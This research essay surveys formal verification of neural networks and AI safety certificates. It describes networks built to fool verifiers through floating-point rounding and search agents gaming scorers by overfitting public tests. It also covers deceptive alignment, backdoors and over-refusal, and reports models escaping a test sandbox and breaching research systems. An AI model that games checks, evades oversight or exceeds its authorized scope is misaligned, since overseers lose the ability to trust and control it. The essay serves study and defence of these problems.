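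The usual remedy is outward rounding. The verifier stores a lower and an upper limit for each number and always rounds the lower one down and the upper one up:

| Order of addition | Exact score | Rounded score | Limits with outward rounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 first | 102 | 100 | 100 to 105 |
| Small numbers first | 102 | 102 | 102 to 102 |

Both pairs of limits enclose the exact score, but the second pair excludes 100, the score on a computer that adds in the first order. A verifier that adds the small numbers first would prove that "seven" wins, while the deployed classifier outputs "one". Outward rounding therefore makes a proof sound for the real-number network, but not necessarily for the deployed network.

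The same thing happens with standard 64-bit numbers. Slides by the car-parts company Continental (2026) give the example of $2^{53} + 1 + 1$, which comes out as $2^{53}$ or $2^{53} + 2$ depending on the order of addition. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, so the order depends on the hardware and software.

A verifier can cover every order of addition with a general limit on rounding error. For a sum, the limit is roughly the number of additions, times the relative error of one rounding, times the total size of the terms. In the example, the limit is 5 × 0.005 × 102, or about 2.6, so the score lies between 99.4 and 104.6 in any order. With 32-bit numbers, the relative error is about 0.00000006. A sum of 1,000 terms with a total size of 100 is off by at most about 0.006, which is too small to reverse a lead of 0.7 unless later layers enlarge the error a lot.

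The danger is greater if someone designs the network to exploit rounding. The expression $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ equals 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. A network can compute this expression with ordinary weights and use the result as a switch, so that the network behaves well in a 64-bit verifier and badly on 32-bit hardware. The project presented in Continental's slides built networks that detect precision and the order of addition in this way, and these networks fooled every verifier the project tested. The slides announce a new verifier that accounts for all orders of addition.

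The problem had been known for years. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard searched for images that disprove complete verifiers' claims. They concluded that a verifier that doesn't model floating-point arithmetic correctly or conservatively gives no guarantee against malicious inputs or weights. They suggested modelling the rounding in both the verifier and the deployed program, or using networks that compute with whole numbers.

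### Verifiers that confirmed false claims

Ordinary programming mistakes can also produce false proofs. In the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of small vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample, so nothing contradicted the result at the time. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the organisers later traced the result to a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. This case is a good reason to ask for independent evidence for ACT's 200 vision-transformer proofs in 2026.

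*SoundnessBench* tests verifiers on networks with known counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues choose a point near a training image and train the network to mislabel it by only a small margin, because a large margin would make the point easy to find. At the same time, they train the network to resist attacks everywhere else nearby. They discard any counterexample that a stronger attack can still find, and they mix in ordinary instances so that developers can't assume every property is false. The benchmark contains 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. A verifier that reports "proved" for one of these properties has a bug. The test exposed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, which some of the same researchers develop.

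The competition adopted a version of this test in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues disclosed that every instance had a counterexample, so a tool could avoid all penalties on the test by never answering "proved". The 2026 description says only that some specifications contain hidden counterexamples.

In 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted 955 wrong results for the tool Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and 28 for five other tools together. α,β-CROWN had one. These counts include claimed violations without a valid counterexample, so they overstate the number of false proofs. Agate's developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

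However, a low count of wrong results is weak evidence of soundness. The tool SobolBox searches for the largest and smallest outputs it can find and reports a property as proved if none of them violates it. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still received credit for 204 proved properties and had only two wrong results, so penalties alone would hardly distinguish it from a sound verifier.

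The organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that violated the input conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the input had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers computed the output with a fixed version of standard software. A counterexample that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output still earned points but could not make another tool's proof count as wrong. Ladner and colleagues concede that cases very close to the boundary still depend on the details of the software.

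### Proofs that a second program can check

A mature verifier is too large and complicated to prove correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the alternative of having the verifier output its proof and checking that proof with a much simpler program.

The two-ReLU network from earlier, where $y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ and $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, illustrates such a proof. To prove $y \le 1.5$, the verifier assumes the opposite, $y > 1.5$, and splits at $x = 0$. On the right half, the network reduces to $y = x$. Adding this to $x \le 1$ gives $y \le 1$, which contradicts the assumption. The left half works the same way with $y = -x$ and $-x \le 1$. The written proof lists the split and, for each half, the conditions to add and their multipliers. The checker confirms that the two halves cover the whole range and that each sum gives a contradiction. It needs only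 addition and multiplication, so it can use exact fractions and avoid rounding. The check doesn't depend on why the verifier chose this split.

Marabou can produce proofs, but its built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a separate checker in Imandra, a system for proving programs correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes this checker as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. The competition does not yet require verifiers to supply proofs, a requirement that Ladner and colleagues call a "longer term goal". Nearly all of the thousands of "proved" results in 2026 therefore depend on trust in the verifiers and on the failure of other tools to refute the results.

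Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) offer a stronger check. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in them, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) notes that relying on a proof Rocq has accepted therefore requires trusting only a small amount of code.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden et al., 2026) defines neural networks inside Lean. The same definition can use real numbers for proofs, 32-bit numbers for running the network and intervals for bounding its outputs. TorchLean includes interval propagation and CROWN-style linear bounds, and it checks certificates from outside verifiers against the network's Lean definition. It can also run networks on graphics processors, but it explicitly leaves that code unverified.

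Other tools are less strict. Vehicle connects neural network verifiers to several proof assistants, so that a proof about a wind controller, for example, can build on a verified property of its network. In the Imandra version described in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), that property is an axiom, which Imandra accepts without proof. A bug in the verifier would therefore carry over into the theorem. Importing the verifier's proofs is future work.

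A third approach is to verify the program code itself, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 examples written in C. The largest network has 170,000 parameters, about 1/800 as many as the largest image classifier in the 2026 competition.

### What still has to be trusted

Even with a kernel-checked proof, several things remain outside the proof:

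- **The match between the file and the deployed model.** Developers usually convert a network to another format before verifying it. George and colleagues warn that a difference in how the two versions pad the edges of an image, for example, gives a valid certificate for the wrong calculation.
- **The match between the arithmetic in the proof and the arithmetic of the hardware.** This includes the order of addition and any unverified code for graphics processors.
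- **The software under the proof.** kirancodes, a blogger, bombarded a verified implementation of the compression library zlib with random inputs and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that runs compiled Lean programs.
- **The axioms.** Lean lets a user write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and it accepts extra axioms if someone declares them. A checker that looks only for the absence of error messages could accept an empty proof.
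- **The specification.** A kernel confirms that a statement follows from its definitions, not that the statement is the one people wanted.

The system in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) accepts a certificate only if Lean's kernel approves it and an automatic audit finds no `sorry` and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones and a declared list. The certificates cover the software around a language model, such as a check on an agent's proposed file operations, but not the model itself. In a small test, this check blocked 67% of injected unsafe actions, while a simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The check missed the other 33% because its formal rules did not cover them.

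### When a search optimizes the score

In an automatic search, a language model or another program proposes a candidate, which might be a network, a training method or a way of computing bounds. The checker scores it, and the search keeps the best candidates and varies them to produce the next ones. FunSearch worked this way on cap sets, where a higher score could only mean a larger cap set. With most other scores, a flaw in the check can also raise a candidate's score, and the search will keep that candidate just as it would keep a real improvement.

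AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, found many such flaws. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on dozens of mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and had to rewrite several checkers after it exploited them. Terence Tao, one of the team, describes a problem about arranging points so that certain distances are equal. The first checker accepted distances that agreed up to a tiny error, and AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, where all the distances were close to 0 and therefore counted as equal. A search can exploit a tolerance that would be harmless if it only had to absorb rounding errors. Tao recommends using exact or interval arithmetic and scoring every uncertain quantity at its worst possible value.

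For alignment measures, some of the flaws are easy to predict.

**A useless model can get a perfect score.** A classifier that always gives the same label has an unlimited certified radius, and a chatbot that always refuses passes every harm oracle. Certified accuracy fixes this for classifiers because it counts only correct labels. A chatbot needs a separate capability score, measured on the same weights with the same sampling settings. Suppose one candidate has a proven pass probability of 0.93 and answers 88% of harmless requests, while another has a pass probability of 1.00 because it refuses everything. If the rules require a model to answer at least 85% of harmless requests, only the first qualifies. The search will probably lower the answer rate as far as the threshold allows, so the threshold should be close to the original model's score. The harmless requests should also resemble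 the harmful ones, or the search may find a model that refuses anything containing a suspicious word.

**A weaker specification is easier to prove.** In the test for leaked email addresses, cutting responses off after four tokens instead of 16 would make most leaks impossible, because few addresses would fit. A smaller $\epsilon$ makes a robustness proof easier, and contradictory input conditions make any claim trivially true. The evaluator should therefore fix the specification, the checker and the sampling settings before the search starts, publish a cryptographic hash of the files, and keep the files where the search can't change them. Running the check on a model known to be bad also helps, because if that model passes, the specification is too weak.

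**Some models are easier to bound than others.** In the study of group operations by Wu and colleagues, someone who chose the network after seeing the results could have reported a bound of almost 100% instead of the average of 50.4%. To compare proof methods, the evaluator should choose the networks, train them from random seeds that the search has never used, and report the average bound across all of them. If the aim is instead to produce a verifiable model, changing the network is allowed, but the capability score must reflect any loss of usefulness.

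ReluSplitter, which supplies one of the competition's benchmarks, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It replaces ReLUs whose inputs always have the same sign with ReLUs whose inputs can have either sign. A verification score can therefore change because of how a network is written, even when its behaviour stays the same. Evaluators can use these rewritten networks to test whether a new verification method works only on networks written in a convenient form.

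### Ten thousand candidates

If the certificate is statistical, a search can also turn up candidates that pass by luck. Suppose it tests 10,000 candidates, and each test has at most a 0.001 probability of certifying a candidate that doesn't meet the standard. The expected number of false certificates is up to 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. It is highest when all the candidates fall just short of the standard, since much worse ones pass less often. If 20 candidates pass, as many as half might have false certificates, and the search would keep all 20.

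The simplest correction divides the allowed failure probability by the number of tests. If the total allowed is 0.001 and there are 10,000 candidates, each test is allowed 0.0000001, and the probability of any false certificate is at most 0.001. The number of samples needed grows only logarithmically as the allowed failure probability shrinks. When every sample passes, the stricter test needs 2.3 times as many samples for the same bound. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep the same number of samples and accept a weaker bound. For the smoothed classifier with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100,000 noisy copies that all get the same label, the certified radius falls from 1.91 to 1.80.

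If nobody knows in advance how many candidates there will be, the evaluator can give candidate number $k$ a failure probability of $0.001 / (k(k+1))$. The first gets 0.0005 and the second 0.00017, and the sum of these probabilities never exceeds 0.001. Candidate 10,000 then needs about 3.7 times as many samples as a single test with a failure probability of 0.001.

Another option is to search with rough estimates and certify only the winner, using fresh samples. This takes the least computation, but it permits only one attempt. If the winner fails, trying the runner-up is a second test and needs a correction.

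All of these corrections assume that each test uses new random samples. If the search reuses a fixed set of samples and chooses new candidates based on earlier results, the candidates can overfit to those samples, and the stated failure probability no longer holds.

Deterministic proofs need no such correction, because a sound checker never confirms a false claim, however many tests it runs. But a bug in the checker is worse than a chance false pass, because retesting usually exposes a lucky candidate, while one that exploits the bug passes every time, so the search keeps it and builds on it.

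### ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center's 2026 contest on mechanistic estimates is an example of many people, and their AI agents, optimizing an exactly computed score. The organisers measure each entry's error.

Entrants to the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and a compute budget. The program must predict each neuron's average output over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. According to Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the setup follows the centre's research on wide random networks. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* allows random sampling, analysis of the weights, mixtures of the two and help from language models. The blogger jamesrahenry puts the prizes at $50,000 for the first phase and $100,000 for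 the second.

The score is the mean squared error on the last layer, multiplied by the share of the compute budget used, and lower is better. A share below 10% counts as 10%. With random sampling, doubling the number of samples halves the expected squared error but doubles the compute, so the score stays the same. An entrant therefore can't improve the score by changing the number of samples, and has to get more accuracy out of each operation.

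One strong entry did so with hardly any analysis of the weights. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reports a score of $1.55 \times 10^{-7}$ on the 50 public networks, 4.2 times better than the reference for random sampling. The program runs every network on the same fixed set of inputs, chosen so that the average of any polynomial up to degree five is exact. A faster way of multiplying matrices reduces the compute further. This is a real improvement and within the rules, but it doesn't explain how a network works, as ARC wants to be able to do. ARC anticipated this to some extent, since part of the prize money rewards algorithmic contributions instead of scores.

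The scoring program can have flaws too. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* invites feedback on how the program counts compute and promises to re-evaluate all earlier Phase 1 submissions if the organisers make major changes before the final version. It also offers prizes of $500 to $5,000 for community contributions, which can include this kind of feedback. Paying people to report loopholes seems a sensible way to protect any score that others will optimize.

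Another entrant, who left almost all of the research and programming to AI agents, describes on the contest forum how the agents went wrong. During the warm-up round, agents running GPT-5.5 suddenly scored much better. The entrant asked a different language model to check the work, and it found that the agents had fitted the program to the public test networks. The entrant then banned this and had other agents inspect new versions. Later, an agent running Claude Fable generated its own test networks. The entrant could not tell whether it had done this for a legitimate reason or to get better scores, and from then on accepted only results from a separate evaluation program.

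The agents also made an honest mistake in statistics. To check whether a method had a systematic error, they ran it three times and averaged the results. If a method has no systematic error and a single run has an average squared error of 3, the average of three runs still has an expected squared error of 1, due entirely to chance. The scripts counted this chance error as systematic and wrongly rejected at least one method. The entrant lost a possible improvement, but a similar mistake in the other direction would have let a bad method through.

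The same write-up gives some evidence on mechanistic estimates. The best purely analytic method for the deep contest networks had a squared error of about $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$, some 17 times that of the entrant's sampling-based method. These figures come from one entrant, and Claude, which wrote that part of the report, advises readers there to recompute them. Still, they suggest that it is hard to get a lower error than clever sampling does on these networks.

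### AI systems and certified bounds

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, AI agents whose work the company reported in August 2026, were also scored by empirical tests rather than proofs. An agent that improves such a score may have found a better method or one that works only on that test, and only new tests can show which. If the score were a sound lower bound on a frozen specification, a higher score would be true of the model however the agent reached it.

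The closest case so far is Vibecheck, the verifier written with Claude Code that came second in the 2026 competition. It combines known techniques with a branch-and-bound program for graphics processors that its developers describe as "maybe new", and it proved 1,947 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. AI agents can therefore help write a verifier that computes competitive bounds. The reliability of those bounds is less clear, because although Vibecheck had no wrong results, the competition would miss a false proof if no other tool found a counterexample.

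No one seems to have published a case of an AI system searching for better compact proofs, though the task suits automatic search. Each candidate would be a program that computes a lower bound on a model's accuracy, together with a Lean proof that the program is sound. Its score could be the average bound it computes on newly trained models within a fixed compute budget. Before checking the proof, the evaluator could run the program on thousands of tiny models whose exact accuracy is known from brute force, including some with deliberately damaged weights. A single bound above the true accuracy would show that the program is unsound. The main obstacle is that Gross and colleagues wrote their soundness arguments on paper. Someone would first have to formalize that kind of argument in Lean, or the search could exploit any gap in it.

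## Judging how much a certificate covers

A certificate can be free of rounding errors, bugs and gaming and still apply to very little of what people worry about. Its *coverage* is the share of the inputs, models and behaviours of concern about which it says anything. Nobody can compute that share as a single number, because nobody can list every behaviour of concern. But a reader can find most of the gaps by asking five questions:

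1. **Which inputs?** The statement may cover one prompt, a small region around one image, or everything the model can receive.
2. **Which model, and how large?** It may be the model people use, a version trained to be easy to verify, or a toy.
3. **Which behaviour?** Examples are a label, a text match in the first few tokens, or an average score.
4. **Which surroundings?** A deployed model may have tools, a memory and other AI agents to talk to.
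5. **How far is the formal statement from the concern behind it?** The practical way to answer is to describe a failure that could happen while the statement stays true.

Here are the answers for one typical result of each kind:

| Question | Certified radius | Verified output bound | Bounded response probability | Compact proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | All images within 0.5 of one photograph | A box around variants of one question | One prompt | All 16.8 million sequences |
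| Model and size | Smoothed ImageNet classifier | Sentence filter, 4,000 parameters | Language models, 4 to 70 billion parameters | One-layer transformer, about 8,300 weights |
| Behaviour | The label stays the same | The filter recognizes a question about whether the user is talking to a machine | No listed email address within 16 tokens | The largest of four numbers, right at least 95.3% of the time on average |
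| Surroundings | None | None, not even the model that computes the embeddings | None | None |
| A failure it permits | A slightly rotated photograph gets the wrong label | The filter works and the chatbot lies anyway | The model reveals a home address | Wrong answers on up to 4.7% of sequences |

No result in the table covers a wide range of inputs for a large model. The compact proof covers every possible input to a model with only a few thousand weights, while the probability bounds apply to models with up to 70 billion parameters, one prompt at a time.

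Computing power is only part of the reason. At BEAVER's speed on secure code, checking ten million prompts a day would take about 580 graphics processors, which a large company could afford. But BEAVER would leave nearly half of those prompts undecided, and the company would need to know the prompts before users typed them.

The surroundings row is empty for all four, and this is the most important gap for AI agents. An agent works in steps, and the result of each action becomes part of the next prompt, so a certificate for the first step doesn't carry over to the second. Even if every possible prompt had a certified pass probability of 97.6%, about BEAVER's ceiling on a typical secure-code prompt, the guaranteed chance of passing all 200 steps of a task would be $0.976^{200}$, or 0.8%. To guarantee 99% over the whole task, each step would need a certified pass probability of 99.995%.

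### Properties that safety arguments need

An argument that an AI system is safe usually relies on broader properties than those in the table. Common examples are being honest, having no hidden aims, staying within authorized scope and accepting correction.

**Honesty** can be checked only through proxies. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) lists truthfulness among the properties that developers might want to specify, but a model that repeats an error from its training data is untruthful and may still be honest. To check truthfulness, a program needs the right answers. It can get them for arithmetic or for theorems in Lean, but for "this bridge is safe" it would need a model of the world. True statements can also deceive. Andrew Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented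 out of context.

To check honesty, a program would have to compare the model's answer with what the model internally treats as true, but there is no agreed formal definition of what a model treats as true. A possible proxy is to ask the same question in two ways and bound the probability that the answers agree, but a model that lies consistently would pass.

**The absence of hidden aims** has no specification either, and ordinary tests are weak evidence for it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a system that recognizes test conditions and behaves well only under them, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in their interpretability survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that red-teaming and other standard behavioural measures are not robust to it.

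In principle, a certificate could work without the missing definition. If a proof ruled out a harmful action on every input, including inputs that reveal whether the model is being tested, the model's aims would not matter. The proof would need the same input coverage as the largest-number proof, but on a model the size of a commercial chatbot. It would also have to work on models that someone has tampered with, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that an attacker can hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without the trigger.

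**Staying within authorized scope** is easier to specify, at least in part. A developer can list the files, network addresses and commands an agent may use, and a program can compare each action with the list. The effects of permitted actions are harder to check. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* imagines a program whose requests all look innocent but happen to trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. A proof that rules this out would need the code of every system the program might reach. The proof therefore lacks a model of the world, even though the relevant part of the world is all software.

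**Accepting correction** splits in a similar way. Engineers can specify what it means for a stop command to end the agent's process, because this is a matter of software and hardware. For the model itself, a natural proxy is the probability that it issues another command after being told to stop. BEAVER could bound this probability for one conversation. But a model that persuades its operators not to tell it to stop would also satisfy the proxy, and ruling this out would require modeling the operators' behavior.

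For this kind of gap, ARC proposes a "catastrophe detector" that a developer could build from several AI models, which together investigate whether an output is dangerous. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. A bound on how often the detector raises an alarm would then still be correct, but it would not cover the catastrophe.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

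In July 2026, OpenAI tested the cybersecurity skills of several models in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, but the models got out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they communicated through unauthorized channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the main one was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

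Three of the four kinds of certificate in the table would have helped little or not at all. A certified radius covers small changes to an input, and nobody had to alter an input for this to happen. A compact proof of anything useful is infeasible for a model this large. A verified output bound could at most have covered a small network that monitors the agents' commands, and only for inputs close to examples its designers had thought of.

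A bounded response probability comes closer. OpenAI could have taken a record of what an agent had seen so far and bounded the probability that the agent's next command would go beyond the permitted scope. Such records may well have existed, because CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. But ordinary sampling from the same records would have revealed a frequent problem with less work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, and it is not clear that a more exact number would have changed that.

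The most relevant guarantee would have been a proof about the software containing the model, for example that no data leave the test environment except to listed addresses. Such a proof requires no assumptions about the model, so it holds for a model of any size and for every message the model might send. There is good evidence that this kind of verification works. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components, such as the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

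The fourth question still applies to this proof. OpenAI's models exploited shared infrastructure, so a proof about the test environment that assumed the shared services were secure would have had a false premise. To prevent the breach, the proof would have had to cover those services, or the engineers would have had to disconnect the test environment from them.

Even perfect containment would not have changed the model. A customer might later give the same model internet access because a task requires it, and the proof about the test environment would not apply there. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. An update to OpenAI's original announcement (OpenAI, 2026) also lists security and model alignment as two separate things to strengthen.

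The incident also shows why it helps to distinguish the four safety properties. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". If that is right, they exceeded their authorized scope while doing their assigned task. A certificate that a model has no hidden aims, if anyone could produce one, might have been true of these models without preventing the breach.

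### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to fill in the missing parts of the table instead of working around them. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its environment. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, a sound upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that converges as computation grows. Only the proof and the sound limit are certificates in the sense used here.

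Dalrymple and colleagues' main argument is that testing cannot give enough confidence when the stakes are high. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing intervention. By the usual calculation for samples with no failures, this shows with 95% confidence only that the car fails less than three times per million miles, not less than once, as one might conclude. Even that bound holds only while the roads stay the same. If human drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars, the test would no longer apply.

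They also point out that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for understanding a system before relying on it, but a weaker one for formal proof, since engineers achieved most of that improvement with calculated loads, tested materials and wide safety margins.

A certified bound on harm holds only if the world model is right. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most one in a million if the world model is right, and experts think there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The overall bound is then about 1%, and a better proof can't meaningfully lower it. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize this and ask for world models that err on the side of caution and allow for uncertainty of unknown size. If it is unclear whether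 a valve will close, for example, the model should include both cases. But a sufficiently cautious world model allows for a disaster after almost any action, so only a system that does nothing passes.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. The comparison supports requiring quantitative bounds better than it supports requiring provable ones, because drug makers rely on clinical trials, which give statistical evidence and not proofs.

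Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme, the largest test of these ideas described here so far. The programme started in 2024 under David Dalrymple, and Nora Ammann now directs it. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its actions against a specification.

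Under Ammann's revised plan, the programme has moved £18 million from training specialized AI models to building software for writing and checking formal models. She says timely international agreement on gatekeepers "has become less likely". The first applications are in cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary AI models had improved faster than he expected, so they would probably learn the necessary skills without the programme's help. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

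By 2026 the programme was mostly certifying things that AI systems make, such as code and designs, and much less the AI systems themselves. As AI agents take over finding proofs, Ammann expects trust to rest on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to check. Part of the programme is therefore about how people can write and audit specifications, and who should decide which risks are acceptable.

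### The sceptics and the replies to them

Dickson thinks the world models and specifications needed for the most serious threats are out of reach in the near term. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would be well worth having, but it would only reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

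Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless to people would require simulating its effect on a human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He also doubts that outsiders could use such proofs, because someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the proof they received describes the system answering them. Ammann lists this among her programme's open problems.

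One reply is that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than his opponents make. A response to his essay points out that they had proposed, among other things, DNA synthesizers that provably will not make certain pathogens. A list of forbidden sequences is a clear specification, and checking a synthesizer against it does not require simulating a body. The proof has the usual limitation that it does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

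Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, accepts most of Dickson's specific points but reaches a different conclusion. He replies that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones that can be verified. He wants to protect infrastructure this way, including software, cryptography and the chips that AI runs on. An untrusted AI could supply a design with a proof, and people could use the design if a trusted checker accepted the proof. When another commenter asked whether he could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro answered that he was focusing on infrastructure. The commenter replied that this would be a partial solution, since a hostile AI could act outside the protected systems.

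Both sides agree that AI will make proofs much easier to find. Dickson expects it to help far less with building world models and writing specifications until AI is well beyond human level, which he thinks would be too late. ARIA is in effect betting that he is wrong by funding tools that help people and AI agents write specifications together. Better theorem proving won't settle this dispute. A specification for something like harmful persuasion would be a convincing answer if critics had tried and failed to break it.

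Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof relative to a world model still leaves people to judge whether the world model is right: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". But moving a problem can help if it becomes easier to inspect. Engineers can compare the equations for a power grid with measurements, which is much easier than finding out what billions of weights do. His objection is much stronger for a chatbot's effect on its users, because there is no comparable set of equations to check.

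He also calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about", even for models with only a few billion parameters. That is too strong as a general claim, because researchers have computed certified radii for image classifiers with up to two billion parameters, which they designed to be certifiable. The claim seems right for broad properties of language models that nobody designed to be verifiable.

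In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young goes further and argues that there are fundamental limits to specifying correct behaviour, not just practical ones. Part of the argument is that verifying the meaning of its own outputs is an NP-complete problem for a system, even in simple forms. Like the hardness result for ReLU networks, this concerns the hardest cases and need not apply to the systems people build. Defining correct behaviour seems a more serious obstacle than computing whether a system meets a given definition.

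### Narrow certificates as parts and as targets

A certificate that covers little can still be useful if it rules out one way a system could fail, as part of a larger safety argument. Even Hatfield-Dodds supports verification as part of a portfolio, and Dickson expects it to keep preventing software faults in cars, drones and power plants. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a "positive safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe, which may combine theory with experiments. For an agent, a proof could cover the isolation of its test environment, and sampling could cover its behaviour on recorded tasks. The conclusion would only be as strong as the evidence about the possible failures that no proof covers.

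Proving a narrow statement sometimes rules out much more than the statement mentions. Jason Gross, who led the first work on compact proofs, gave Filan the example of a web browser that never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. An attacker who could run any code on the computer could also print documents, so a proof that unwanted printing never happens also rules out attacks that let someone run any code. The proof has to cover every input, because an attacker may be able to cause even very rare unwanted printing at will.

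Gross hopes for something similar with AI models. The theorem could use a weak proxy for safety, such as "another model looks at the output and calls it safe". People could study a short enough proof to learn why the outputs pass, and the same parts of the model might also determine whether the outputs really are safe. Filan objected that the hardest problems are outputs that only look good and catastrophes on inputs that nobody thinks to try. Gross suggested proving the statement over a much wider set of inputs, such as all sequences up to a given length. Filan pointed out that this makes the proof harder to find, and he ended the exchange more pessimistic about finding such proofs, which Gross said was warranted.

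Gross doesn't expect compact proofs for large models as companies now deploy them. He thinks they may be possible where the stakes are high enough for developers to simplify or retrain the model first. If the goal is a guarantee, he considers it much more sensible to prove things about what an AI produces. An AI could write a small program for a critical task, along with a proof that the program works, and the AI would not need to be part of the system. Filan replied that aeroplanes still have pilots and airports still have human controllers, probably because nobody has managed to write those jobs down as programs. Hatfield-Dodds similarly points out that explicit software can't compete with machine learning on some tasks, and that someone still has to deal with the risks of the systems that do them.

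Proofs may also be useful as a goal for AI systems that do research. Gross describes a proven bound as a solid target that a very powerful optimizer can't meet by cheating. Dalrymple told ARIA that feedback from a proof checker is much harder to "reward hack" than ordinary software tests, because the code has to be correct in all cases, not only the tested ones. This is probably the strongest current argument for narrow certificates. It concerns the quality of the training signal and doesn't require the theorem to be about safety. An AI trained this way should get better at proving what people ask it to prove, but people still have to choose which statements are worth proving.

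### Does effort follow what people can measure?

If exact scores make good targets, researchers and their AI agents may spend their time on whatever has an exact score. Honesty and hidden aims would then get less attention than certified radii for image classifiers, even if everyone agreed that honesty and hidden aims mattered more. Hatfield-Dodds comes close to this worry when he says he would rather people did threat modelling directly, asking what could go wrong and why. Dickson ends his essay by urging researchers to look beyond formal verification for answers to the most serious threats. Barez and colleagues warn of a different risk, that guarantees built on an incomplete understanding of a model "may fail unexpectedly". People who rely on such a guarantee may be less careful than they would be without it.

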